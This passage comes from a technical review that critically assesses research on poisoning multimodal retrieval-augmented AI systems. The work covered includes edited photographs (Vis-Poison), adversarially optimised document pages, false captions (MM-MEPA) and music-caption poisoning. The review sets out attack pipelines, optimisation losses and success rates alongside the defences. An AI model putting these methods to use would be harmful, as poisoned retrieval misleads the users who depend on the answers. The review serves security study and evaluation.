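|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Remove unusual or very dense groups of images | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| The same for texts | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Remove entries whose image and text disagree | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Remove texts that a language model finds improbable | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Remove outliers among the retrieved entries | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
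| Remove entries with unusually high similarity | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Remove entries with low similarity | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

Most of these filters are designed to detect anomalies, but M3Att images are more typical than most. They sit at the centre of a cluster, and their reports follow the usual style.

Yang and colleagues describe retrieval as largely unchanged under the filters, which is fair for most of them. But the filter that checks whether image and text match lowered the share of queries with a poisoned entry in the top five by 18 percentage points, though that share stayed above half. This filter worked much better against M3Att than against *MM-PoisonRAG*, where the attacker generates each picture from its false caption. An M3Att image starts out paired with a true report, and the attacker then changes both the pixels and the wording, which may loosen the match.

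Yang and colleagues tested whether people, rather than filters, could find the poisoned reports by asking two doctoral students in medicine to search pools of 200. The students' average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reports found with the share of flagged reports that were poisoned, was 0.09 when 2 of the 200 reports were poisoned and 0.49 when 20 were.

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that experts struggle to identify the poisoned reports, but F1 is almost bound to be low when so few reports are poisoned. A reader who caught 80% of the poisoned reports but wrongly flagged 18% of the genuine ones would score about 0.08 in the first pool and 0.47 in the last. The results are therefore compatible with readers who catch most of the poisoned reports but raise so many false alarms that checking a whole collection would take a lot of work. The students also judged only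 the texts, whereas a radiologist with the X-ray could check whether the heart was actually enlarged.

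## Vis-Poison, visual documents and MM-MEPA: changing only the image or only the text

In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Poisoned-MRAG and M3Att, the attacker controls both the image and the text of an entry. Many operators would let an outsider control only one of the two. A news archive may buy its photographs from an agency but let readers write the captions. A travel site may accept anyone's photographs but replace the accompanying text with captions written by a model.

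Three attacks change only the image or only the text. Vis-Poison alters a photograph, and MM-MEPA alters the text that accompanies one. The third attack targets collections of scanned pages, where entries have no separate text.

### A small edit to a genuine photograph

One WebQA question asks for the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester, England. A genuine photograph shows red downspouts. In *Vis-Poison*, published in August 2026, Liang and colleagues turn the downspouts black and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The edited picture still looks like the pub, so it should rank about as high as the original for a question about the pub, but a generator that uses the downspouts in the picture to answer the question will answer "black".

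Starting from a real photograph avoids the poor matches that image generators can produce. For example, a generator asked for a blue-chinned sapphire, a species of bird, may draw a generic blue bird that doesn't match the question well.

Three models share the work:

1. The planner receives the question, the false answer and the photograph, and writes instructions for the smallest edit that would make the false answer true. It may change a sign that is already in the scene but may not add a caption or floating words.
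2. The editor, an image-editing model, carries out the instructions.
3. The verifier checks whether the new picture clearly supports the false answer. If not, it explains what is wrong and the planner can try again.

Liang and colleagues used open models on a single consumer graphics card and allowed one attempt per picture. The verifier accepted 4,416 of 6,046 pictures, or 73%. In a test with 180 questions, replacing the planner with a fixed instruction lowered the acceptance rate from 74.4% to 58.3%.

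Excluding the pictures that the verifier rejected also makes the attack look stronger. In that test, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer for 73.9% of the 134 accepted pictures but for 60.0% of all 180, so the rejected pictures worked only about 20% of the time. All the success rates below count accepted pictures only. Liang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the attacker prepares the pictures in advance and can discard failures before uploading. That is fair for an attacker who can choose among questions, but one who needs a false answer to a particular question has about a one-in-four chance of having the first picture rejected.

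### Finding the edited photograph

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of retrieval. In the first, a model writes a caption for each picture and the retriever compares the question with the captions. In the second, the retriever compares the question with the pictures themselves in a shared embedding space. Both pass only the top-ranked picture to the generator, so the captions are used only for search.

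Caption search, in which a model describes the edited picture in words, is unlikely to reveal the attack because a captioner usually describes the whole scene. When Liang and colleagues asked a Qwen model to caption a picture of a rooster, it attended to the whole bird, but when they asked how many toes a rooster has, it attended to the foot. A caption of the pub will probably not mention its downspouts, so the edit matters only when the generator processes the question.

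The edits also changed the embeddings only slightly. In 180 pairs of original and edited pictures, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two caption embeddings was below 0.2 for 88.3% of pairs, and the distance between the two image embeddings was below 0.2 for 98.9%.

In the main test, Liang and colleagues added 1,260 edited pictures, one per question, to photographs from two general collections, COCO and Flickr30k. The table shows how often the edited picture ranked first among 30,000 entries.

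| Question compared with | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, written by nine different models | 57.2–79.8% | 67.0–88.0% |
| Images, with three different retrievers | 66.75–84.05% | 70.87–87.70% |

The choice of captioner affected the rate more than the size of the collection did. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on COCO, the rate fell from 92.8% among 1,000 entries to 79.8% among 30,000. Llama 4 Scout's captions produced the lowest rate, 57.2%, perhaps because a weaker model is less likely to name the particular pub or bird the question is about.

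These rates probably overstate the threat to a collection that could answer the question correctly. COCO and Flickr30k hold everyday scenes, few of which relate to a pub in Chester. A collection that can answer the question about the downspouts presumably includes a genuine photograph of them. The edited picture would be nearly identical to that photograph, and which one ranked higher would depend on how the edit changed the score.

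End-to-end success requires the edited picture to rank first and the generator to give the false answer. The success rate ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% across six generators and the two 30,000-entry collections, depending on the captioner or retriever. The highest rate for each generator and kind of search was between about 55% and 65%.

These figures are close to the product of the two success rates. With the best image retriever on COCO, the edited picture ranked first 84.05% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer for 69.5% of the pictures it received. The product is 58.4%, and the measured rate was 58.97%. A picture that is easy to find therefore seems about as likely as others to mislead the generator.

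### Does the picture override knowledge?

A false answer is less surprising when the generator had no idea of the right one. Liang and colleagues therefore put each question to the generator without any picture first. They define the poison override rate as

$$\text{POR}=P\big(\text{false answer with the edited picture}\mid\text{right answer without a picture}\big)$$

It averaged 62.4% across the six generators. The corresponding rate for questions that a generator got wrong on its own follows from the other averages. The generators answered 49.3% of questions correctly without a picture, and gave the false answer to 69.8% of all questions with the edited one. If $r$ is the missing rate, then

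$$0.698\approx0.493\times0.624+0.507\,r$$

which gives $r\approx0.77$. Prior knowledge helped, then, but it protected the generators in only a minority of cases.

The 62.4% override rate is a poor measure of how easily a picture overrides real knowledge, because the test counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether the 1849 Liberty head coin has an odd or even number of stars, so a generator that guesses will be right half the time. The override rate was higher on the hard questions (69.1%) than on the easy ones (60.6%), which fits this explanation, because a correct answer to a hard question is more likely to be a guess.

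The prompt also matters because it tells the generator to answer "based on the retrieved image". A model that would correctly say the downspouts are red without that image may answer "black" because it is following this instruction. Many real systems give similar instructions because retrieval is meant to correct outdated knowledge, so the result is still relevant to them. But it doesn't show how often a generator would contradict the image if the prompt allowed it to.

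### Some edits mislead better than others

Changing colours worked best, succeeding 86.9% of the time once the generator had the picture. Replacing one object with another came next at 83.0%. In one such edit, Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book in his self-portrait as Saint Paul. Changing the number of objects worked 58.0% of the time, and rearranging them worked 53.9% of the time. Liang and colleagues suggest that generators are less reliable at counting and spatial reasoning, which would make them worse at reading both false and true evidence.

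An attacker can account for this by choosing questions about colour. More than a fifth of the accepted pictures were colour edits, so such questions are easy to find, at least in WebQA.

Filters caught few of the edited pictures. The forgery detector TruFor flagged 3.89% of a sample of 180, and checking the same pictures' captions for malicious instructions and false claims blocked 22.78%. The 22.78% shows that the edit sometimes appears in the caption, but usually the caption contains nothing false to check.

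### When every entry is a picture of a page

Visual-document RAG stores each page of a PDF as a screenshot, which keeps the charts, tables and layout that text extraction would lose. The retriever compares the question with the page images, and the generator reads the retrieved pages. Because the pages have no separate captions to alter, an attacker must use the same pixels both to get a page retrieved and to change the answer.

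*One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) studies what one such page can do. The attacker uses either a targeted page, which is meant to make the system answer one or a few questions falsely without affecting the others, or a universal page, which is meant to make the system useless for every question.

The white-box attacker starts from an ordinary page and changes its pixels to minimise

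$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_R\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\mathcal{L}_G$$

The first part concerns retrieval. With $Q^+$ for the target questions, $Q^-$ for the others and $S(q,I')$ for the similarity between a question and the altered page,

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,I')$$

This loss falls as the page moves towards the target questions and away from the rest. For the generation part, write $p(a\mid q,I')$ for the probability that the generator gives answer $a$ when it receives the question and the altered page, together with any other pages the system would return:

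$$\mathcal{L}_G=-\sum_{q\in Q^+}\log p(a_q^{\text{false}}\mid q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^-}\log p(a_q^{\text{true}}\mid q,I')$$

The second sum keeps the page harmless if someone retrieves it with another question. For a universal page, $Q^-$ is empty, so the sum over $Q^-$ drops out of both losses. Shereen and colleagues weighted retrieval twice as heavily as generation, took 250 steps and capped the change at 8/255, half the limit for the adversarial hubs.

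The experiments compared CLIP with two newer encoders trained to find documents, ColPali and GME. The main test used 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence. The table shows how often the altered page ranked first for its target questions. The ranges cover three small open generators.

| Target | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
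| Two unrelated questions, two false answers | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Five related questions, one reply | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Every question | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for one question come from five starting pages, so 60% means three successes. In a second collection, which held restaurants' sustainability reports, the page for one question ranked first in every attempt with all three encoders. The targeted attack therefore clearly works on modern encoders, but five pages are too few to make much of the difference between 40% and 80%.

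Shereen and colleagues measured the generation condition by the average similarity between the reply and the attacker's chosen answer, where 1 means a verbatim match. This isn't a success rate. For single questions, pages that had no effect on the generator still scored about 0.46, because an ordinary reply concerns the same subject as the false one. With GME, the altered pages scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the generators repeated the false answer almost word for word. With ColPali and the generator InternVL3, the score was 0.55, only slightly above the 0.46 baseline. In these tests, the generator received the altered page whether or not the retriever had found it.

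### Why no page answers every question in the newer encoders

When given the universal page, most generators replied "I will not reply to you!" to nearly every question, as the attacker intended, so the page met the generation condition in most setups. But with ColPali and GME, the page never ranked first in the main test and reached the top five for only 5% to 19% of questions.

Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. In a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings, the questions form one cluster and the pages another, so an image pushed into the question cluster is close to every question. In ColPali and GME, question and page embeddings are mixed together, and no single region contains all the questions. One would expect this result from the hub experiments, where a universal hub outranked the correct images because they scored so low.

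The three encoders also differ in size, architecture and training, so the comparison can't show that the gap alone is responsible. ColPali, for instance, stores many embeddings per page instead of one. Its score, called MaxSim, finds the best-matching part of the page for each word or word fragment in the question and adds up the results:

$$S(q,I)=\sum_i\max_j\ q_i\cdot d_j$$

Here $q_i$ are the embeddings of the question's parts and $d_j$ those of the page. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average and attacked again, the universal page ranked first for 25% of questions. An average turns the sum into a single dot product between two combined embeddings, so the centroid method applies. But when they instead averaged the embeddings and compared the averages by cosine similarity, the page ranked first for only 5%. MaxSim thus provides part of the protection, and the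 arrangement of the embedding space presumably provides more.

The attack on CLIP did less harm to retrieval than a reader might infer from the 90–98% figure, because CLIP is poor at finding documents. Before the attack, it ranked the right page first for only 21% of the questions, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. An operator who chose an encoder for accuracy would already have avoided CLIP, the vulnerable one.

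### Attackers without access to the models

Universal attacks almost completely failed when the attacker did not know the models. Pages optimised on other encoders and generators never ranked first, and neither did images generated by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Optimising one page against several models helped only if the set included the encoder under attack. Even then, the page ranked first for 7% of questions with CLIP and none with the other encoders.

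For single questions, black-box attacks had mixed results. Shereen and colleagues call them ineffective in their results section but successful in their conclusion. Pixel patterns did not transfer in this setting either. The images drawn by GPT-5 and Gemini did better, but each tended to meet only one of the two conditions.

| Image drawn by | Ranked first | Similarity of the reply to the false answer |
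|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60–100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 20–40% | 0.63–0.88 |

Against the baseline of 0.46, Gemini's images reached the generator but hardly influenced it. GPT-5's images often misled the generator but seldom reached it. "Partly successful" seems a fair description. (The request also named the encoder, the generator and the dataset, which a true black-box attacker would have to guess.)

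The drawn images worked through visible writing, which both the encoder and the generator can read, so they are image versions of the false passages in *PoisonedRAG*. A more obvious method would be to submit a plausible PDF containing a false statement. Such a document needs no pixel optimisation and looks like everything else in the collection, so it may well be more dangerous than any of the altered pages in this experiment.

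Pages that the attacker had optimised to appear alone failed when the system returned five pages instead of one. With CLIP, the average similarity for the targeted attack fell from 1.00 to −0.05. The target in this test seems to have been the refusal, for which the baseline is near zero. When the attacker optimised for five pages, the similarity recovered to 0.57. Rewording the questions made no difference to retrieval in most setups, but for ColPali the attacker's page ranked first only 20% of the time, down from 60%.

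### A false caption beside a genuine photograph

In MM-MEPA, which Edemacu and Shokri presented in March 2026, the attacker leaves the photograph unchanged and writes only its metadata (the caption, tags or alternative text). In one example, a question asks about the style of P. Susheela's earrings in a photograph, and the poisoned caption falsely describes them as studs.

The attack assumes a retriever that scores the image and the text together. With $e_q$, $e_I$ and $e_t$ for the embeddings of the question, the image and the text,

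$$\text{score}(q,I,t)=\alpha\,e_q\cdot e_I+(1-\alpha)\,e_q\cdot e_t$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Since the attacker can't change the image, only the second term is open to manipulation. A caption that simply repeated the question would score well, but it might fail a check that the caption fits the picture. Edemacu and Shokri therefore look for the text that solves

$$\max_t\ e_q\cdot e_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_I\cdot e_t\ge\tau$$

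where $\tau$ is the lowest similarity to the image that the attacker considers safe.

Text can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, so the attacker generates several captions and selects one. GPT-4.1 mini writes them from the question, the correct answer and a description of the image. Each caption must state a plausible wrong answer exactly once, in a neutral and factual tone. The attacker discards captions whose similarity to the image is below $\tau$ and, from the rest, keeps the one closest to the question. This selection requires an encoder, so an attacker without access to the operator's encoder would have to use a public one.

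Edemacu and Shokri added one false caption per question to the collection and left the genuine entry in place. The generators, LLaVA and BLIP-2, received both the images and the captions. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark and retriever | False caption retrieved | Right image retrieved, before and after | LLaVA correct, before and after | Attack success, BLIP-2 | Attack success, LLaVA |
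|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 40.4% | 96.5%, 57.4% | 59.6%, 41.3% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 86.5% | 15.2%, 1.3% | 37.8%, 11.3% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 94.1% | 78.5%, 64.8% | 39.4%, 6.3% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 11.4% | 15.7%, 14.3% | 34.0%, 29.5% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The success rate of "up to 91%" in the abstract is for SigLIP on MultimodalQA. That retriever rarely found the right image even before the attack, so the false caption rarely had to compete with it. With the three retrievers that worked properly on this benchmark, the rates were 48% to 53% for BLIP-2 and 37% to 40% for LLaVA.

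The scoring method also inflates these rates, because it counts an attack as successful if the generator's answer appears anywhere in the false caption, and a caption contains more than the false claim. In the last row, the retriever returned the false caption for only 11.4% of questions, but the attack was counted as successful for 25.4%. At least about half of those successes must therefore have occurred without the caption reaching the generator.

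The fall in accuracy is better evidence. With OpenCLIP on WebQA, LLaVA's share of correct answers dropped from 39.4% to 6.3%, even though the retriever still returned a correct image for 64.8% of questions. The context held two entries, so the generator often had genuine evidence but still answered from the false caption.

### Rewording the question and comparing the caption with the image

Edemacu and Shokri tested two defences. One of them, rewording the questions, hardly affected retrieval. On MultimodalQA, CLIP retrieved the false caption for 40.9% of the reworded questions and 40.4% of the originals. Attack success fell slightly in most cases, for example from 91.6% to 87.1% in the strongest setup.

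The other defence compares each caption with its image. The similarity scores of false and genuine captions overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The overlap is partly deliberate, because the attacker has already discarded captions that fit the picture badly. A single wrong detail also barely changes an embedding, so the embedding of "A woman wearing stud earrings" is close to that of a photograph of a woman in any earrings.

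A better check would examine the detail itself, and Edemacu and Shokri suggest comparing captions with particular regions of the image. A model given the photograph and asked "Is she wearing stud earrings?" might catch this caption, but not a false claim about something the picture doesn't show, such as where it was taken.

### Why false captions failed in one system and worked in another

Ha and colleagues found that false captions alone did not work on one of the same benchmarks with a LLaVA generator. The two papers are easier to reconcile when we consider what happens to two entries with the same picture.

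Suppose the collection holds a photograph $I$ with its true caption $t$, and the attacker adds a copy with a false caption $t^*$. Under Edemacu and Shokri's formula, the scores differ by

$$\text{score}(q,I,t^*)-\text{score}(q,I,t)=(1-\alpha)\,(e_q\cdot e_{t^*}-e_q\cdot e_t)$$

The image term is the same for the copy and the original, so it cancels when their scores are compared. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, so that the retriever gives text some weight, the copy outranks the original whenever its caption is closer to the question. Edemacu and Shokri don't report the value of $\alpha$ they used, but within that range it affects only how the copy ranks against other pictures.

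Ha and colleagues' retriever ignores captions ($\alpha=1$), so the difference is zero and the two entries tie. Their results fit this well. When they attached the false caption to a copy of the original image, the retriever returned the copy for 43.2% of questions and the original for 48.0%, close to an even split. When they used a blank or unrelated image instead, the retriever never returned it.

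So the false caption often did reach the top of the results, contrary to Ha and colleagues' statement that text-only poisoning left retrieval unaffected. But it seems to have had no effect on the generator. The system gave the attacker's answer to 4.8% of questions and the correct answer to 60.0%, both with the copied image and with the blank one, which the retriever never returned.

LLaVA may have relied on the picture over the caption, since the copied photograph still showed the right answer. But in Edemacu and Shokri's experiments, LLaVA often repeated false claims from captions paired with genuine photographs. The wording of the captions may account for some of the difference. Alternatively, the captions may never have entered LLaVA's prompt in this test, which would explain the identical figures for the copied and blank images. However, Ha and colleagues describe the generator as receiving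 whole image-text pairs.

In the same ablation, Ha and colleagues also added random noise to copies of the original images, and the retriever never returned these copies. If that result is right, even slight damage can make a copy rank below its original every time, and Vis-Poison's edited photograph of the pub might do much worse in a collection that contains the genuine one. But the result needs checking, because every figure reported for the noisy copies is identical to the one for unrelated photographs, so the table may contain a mistake.

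The attacker's ability to overwrite entries matters as much as how the retriever ranks them. Ha and colleagues' attacker can only add entries. Edemacu and Shokri's threat model also allows changes to existing captions, as on a site where users can edit descriptions, although their experiments only add new ones. If an attacker replaces the true caption, no other entry has the same picture. Even a retriever that ignores text would then return the false caption as often as it used to return the true one. In Ha and colleagues' simplest setup, that was 83.2% of the time. The attacker would still need a generator that reads the caption and relies on it.

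Which half an attacker has to change therefore depends on what each component receives.

| System | Retriever compares the question with | Generator receives | Half to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Image | Image and caption | Image |
| Liang and colleagues, caption search | Caption written by a model | Image | Image |
| Liang and colleagues, image search | Image | Image | Image |
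| Shereen and colleagues | Page image | Page image | Image |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Image and caption | Image and caption | Caption is enough |

Replacing contributed captions with model-written ones removes MM-MEPA's payload completely, but Vis-Poison was designed to attack systems that do this. Accepting photographs only from trusted sources keeps out the edited picture of the pub but does not stop someone from attaching a false caption to a genuine photograph.

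## Poisoned captions in text-to-music generation

In the MM-MEPA experiments, false captions misled LLaVA even though it also received the genuine photographs. Some music systems rely on captions even more, because they search a collection of captioned recordings but pass only the captions to the generator. An attacker who writes an entry's caption therefore controls everything the generator receives from that entry. Wen, Zhang and colleagues exploited this in *Mental Damage* (May 2026) to steer requests for calm or restful music towards music with the opposite purpose, such as horror soundtracks.

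### Why music systems retrieve captions

A text-to-music model generates audio from a written description. People often describe what they want the music for, as in "calm music for studying", but the captions these models learn from mostly describe sound, such as the instruments, tempo, texture and echo. A request for study music doesn't specify any of these, so either solo piano or soft electronic music would satisfy it.

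One remedy is to expand the request before generation. The system finds captions similar to the request and adds details from them, so that "calm music for studying" becomes a request for a slow, piano-led piece with soft dynamics and no sudden loud notes. The system can append the captions to the request or have a language model rewrite the request and captions as one description.

In *Enhancing Text-to-Music Generation Through Retrieval-Augmented Prompt Rewrite*, Ding, McFee and colleagues (2025) had participants pick useful terms from captions in MusicCaps, a public dataset. GPT-3.5 then worked those terms into a new description for the generator Stable Audio 2.0. Listeners rated the music from these rewritten requests higher than the music from the novices' originals, and retrieval did better overall than a rewriting method based on fine-tuning.

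The borrowed details can also do harm. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation*, trained a generator on captions with fixed fields, such as mood, tempo and instruments. A language model copied the user's wishes into the matching fields, and the researchers tried several ways of filling the rest. Music made with random values from the training data followed the request less closely than music made with those fields left empty, scoring 0.657 instead of 0.722 on a measure of how many requested features it contained, where 1 means all of them. Neither of the two measures of audio quality got worse. Unsuitable details can therefore make the music follow the request less closely without making it sound broken, which is what an attacker would want.

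### A caption in two parts

In Wen and colleagues' scenario, an operator builds the knowledge base from public collections of music and captions. The attacker can add entries to those collections but has no access to the operator's database, retriever or generator. For a request $q$ and an opposed use $t$, the attacker writes a caption

$$c_p=c_{\text{anchor}}(q)\,\|\,c_{\text{payload}}(t)$$

where $\|$ joins the two parts end to end. The anchor repeats the purpose of the request, for example "calm study music", so that the retriever selects the caption. The payload describes the sound of the music that the attacker wants. This is the same construction as in *PoisonedRAG*, where a copy of the question precedes a false passage.

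The two parts compete, because words that suit horror music make the caption less similar to a request for calm music. Wen and colleagues express this as

$$\max_{c_p}\ \mathcal{R}(c_p;q)+\lambda\,\mathcal{S}(c_p;t)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures how plausibly the caption matches the request, $\mathcal{S}$ measures how strongly it steers the music towards $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The best caption would nearly copy the request if $\lambda$ were close to zero, and would be a vivid description of horror music that no request for study music retrieves if $\lambda$ were very large.

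The payload avoids words such as "horror" or "spooky" and instead describes sounds, such as distant echoing chimes or sustained notes slightly out of tune. Wen and colleagues expect these details to steer the generator more reliably than a genre label because training captions contain so many such details. A filter that searches captions for frightening words would also find nothing.

### Opposed in use, similar in sound

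Some targets are easier to hide in a caption than others. Rock music is a poor companion for studying, but it is also loud, fast and rhythmically busy, so its description clashes with any caption about calm music. Music for a haunted-house scene can be as slow and sparse as music for studying. With $s$ for the kind of music requested, the attacker chooses

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t}\big(\mathrm{Oppose}_{\text{func}}(s,t)-\mathrm{Conflict}_{\text{desc}}(s,t)\big)$$

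The first term is high when the two kinds of music serve contrary purposes, and the second is high when they sound different. These invented scores show how the rule works for a request for calm study music:

| Candidate target | Opposition in use | Conflict in sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lullaby | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rock | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Horror film music | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An earlier manuscript of *Mental Damage* multiplied the conflict term by an adjustable weight $\beta$. In this example, a weight below 0.2 would select rock and a weight above 3.5 would select the lullaby, which would be easy to hide but pointless. The later version drops the weight, which is the same as setting it to 1.

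These formulas describe the attacker's aims more than the procedure. Wen and colleagues don't explain how to compute either term. In their experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the targets and wrote the captions from written instructions.

### A request for sleep music

In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for very slow, simple music to help them fall asleep. The attacker's target is "ritualistic dark drone ambient", a style built on long, unbroken notes. Sleep music and dark drone can both be extremely slow and low in pitch, with hardly any melody, so a description of those features fits either.

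Four of the five poisoned captions begin by echoing the request, with words such as "slow", "simple" and "sleep". They then describe long, low tones, and some add layers slightly out of tune with each other, which produces a slow throbbing. The fifth has no anchor and describes a dense cluster of low notes with a persistent rumble, so it probably has the strongest payload and the lowest chance of being retrieved.

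The other captions are surprisingly mild. One mentions held tones with a soft low end, slow changes and no pulse, which could accurately describe music for sleeping. This is a weakness of the rule for choosing targets. The more the target sounds like what the user wanted, the less the attack has to change and the less harm it may do. The attack could succeed by Wen and colleagues' measure and still produce music that helps the user sleep.

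### The experiment

The knowledge base was MusicCaps, which has 5,521 captions, each describing a ten-second clip from YouTube. The retriever was CLAP and the generator was Meta's text-to-music model MusicGen-small. Wen and colleagues sampled 50 categories of request and used one request from each, with five poisoned captions per request.

That makes 250 poisoned captions, or 4.3% of the collection if they were all in it together. If the researchers tested one request at a time, the share was only 0.09%. *Mental Damage* doesn't specify which they did, and the difference matters for the claim that a small number of captions is enough.

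CLAP can compare text with sound, but here it compares the request with each stored caption, which is also text. The modality gap and the recordings therefore do not affect the ranking. An attacker has to supply a recording with each poisoned caption, but any recording would do, whereas the adversarial hubs for sound depended on altered audio.

MusicCaps is also a finished dataset, so an outsider can't add captions to the original. An attacker would probably have to publish a modified copy or contribute to a collection that accepts uploads, then wait for an operator to use it. The experiment starts with the poisoned captions already in the operator's collection.

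### How many poisoned captions the generator received

Wen and colleagues report precision, the poisoned share of the $k$ retrieved captions, and recall, the share of the five injected captions that the retriever returned. If $m$ is the average number of poisoned captions among the results, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{m}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{m}{5}$$

With $k=3$, recall can't exceed 60%, because the system retrieves only three captions and the attacker has five. With $k=10$, precision can't exceed 50%, because at most five of the ten retrieved captions can be the attacker's.

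| $k$ | Average number of poisoned captions | Precision | Highest possible precision | Recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.94 | 98.0% | 100% | 58.8% | 60% |
| 5 | 4.54 | 90.8% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.72 | 47.2% | 50% | 94.4% | 100% |

All three results are close to the limit. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.735 with $k=3$, 0.908 with $k=5$ and 0.629 with $k=10$, while the highest possible scores were 0.75, 1 and 0.67. The score is highest with $k=5$ mainly because the limit is highest there, so it doesn't show that the attack worked much better in that setting. With $k=3$, poisoned captions took 147 of the 150 places in the results across the 50 requests.

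Part of this success comes from the collection. A typical MusicCaps caption describes the recording, such as a live performance of a DJ scratching records over a hip-hop song, but doesn't mention what a listener might use the music for. A caption that mentions sleep therefore has little competition when someone asks for sleep music. Real-world collections probably share this weakness.

The test also helped the attacker in a less realistic way, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the requests and the captions. The captions for the sleep request reuse several of its words. A real user would choose different words, and Wen and colleagues did not test reworded requests. People ask for sleep or study music in fairly similar ways, so I expect the attack would keep most, but not all, of its retrieval rate, though this is a guess.

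### How far the music moved towards the target

Wen and colleagues also used CLAP to evaluate the music, comparing each generated clip with the user's request and with the name of the attacker's target. The table gives average cosine similarities, not attack success rates.

| $k$ | Similarity to the target, clean | Similarity to the target, poisoned | Similarity to the request, clean | Similarity to the request, poisoned |
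|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Similarity to the target rose by 71%, 80% and 95%. Wen and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling, which fits only the last row well.

The rise was 0.20 in absolute terms in every row, even though the poisoned share of the captions fell from 98% to 47%, which left about five genuine captions. One possible reason is that the poisoned captions ranked near the top and MusicGen gave more weight to the start of a long description. Another is that captions about sound rarely contradict each other. A music generator can add a low rumble to a soft piano, whereas an image generator given a red door and a green door has to choose between them. Either way, retrieving more captions looks like weak protection for this kind of system.

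### Did the music still match the request?

Wen and colleagues report that the similarity to the request stayed "largely unchanged", at about 0.30, which is true for $k=10$. It fell by 0.05 for $k=3$ and by 0.04 for $k=5$, their default.

These drops look small beside a rise of 0.20, but CLAP scores for music occupy a narrow range. With $k=3$, the clean music scored 0.33 against the request and 0.28 against the opposed target, a difference of only 0.05. The poisoned music scored 0.28 against the request, so it matched what the user wanted no better than the clean music had matched its opposite. (The comparison is rough, since a conversational request and a short genre label may score differently for reasons unrelated to the music.)

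Wu and colleagues' best combination of generator and language model raised the CLAP score on a public set of music descriptions from 0.320 to 0.351, which they treat as a clear improvement. A loss of 0.05 is larger than that gain, although the two teams may have used different versions of CLAP. Wen and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across their 50 requests, so chance could account for some of the drop.

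They may still be right that checking relevance to the request is unlikely to expose the attack, because an operator sees one clip at a time and scores probably vary by more than 0.05 between ordinary requests.

### CLAP as retriever and judge

Using CLAP for both jobs would be a serious flaw if the attacker had optimised the captions against it, because the music might then affect CLAP's output through quirks of the model while sounding much the same to a listener. Claude wrote these captions without access to CLAP, so this is less of a concern here.

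A blind spot that affects both retrieval and scoring is more of a problem. If CLAP barely distinguishes restful drones from sinister ones, it will retrieve a caption about sinister drones for a sleep request and also score the resulting music as a fair match. The attack would look stealthy by its CLAP score even if any listener could hear the difference.

CLAP's scores also agree poorly with human judgement. Wu and colleagues compared them with people's preferences using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.165 for general listeners, 0.211 for professional musicians and 0.235 for expert ratings in a public benchmark. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) also reports a low correlation between CLAP scores and people's ratings of how well generated audio matched its text. But averages over 50 requests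 are more reliable than single scores, and a rise of 0.20 is large for this metric, so the poisoned captions almost certainly changed the music.

It is less clear what they changed. The target in the sleep example is "ritualistic dark drone ambient", and the poisoned captions specify drones, so music with more drones should score closer to that label even if it sounds neither dark nor ritualistic. A simple control would be to score the same clips against a pleasant label with the same sound, such as "gentle drone ambient for sleep". If similarity to that label rose just as much, the attack would have changed the texture of the music without reversing its purpose.

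A more detailed metric could help. Wu and colleagues' Music DSG breaks a request into yes/no questions about tempo, mood, instruments and other features, and has other models answer them from the audio. For poisoned sleep music, the answer might be yes to "Is it slow?" and no to "Is it calm?", a difference that a single similarity score would average out. Music DSG's correlation with the preferences of general listeners was 0.421, much better than CLAP's but far from perfect.

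Wen and colleagues did not run a listening test, so the "mental damage" in their title is a hypothesis. Such tests are feasible, since Lanzendörfer and Wattenhofer (2025) collected 15,000 comparisons of generated songs from 2,500 people. In a far smaller study, people could listen to the clean and poisoned clips and choose which they would rather fall asleep to.

### Untested parts of the design

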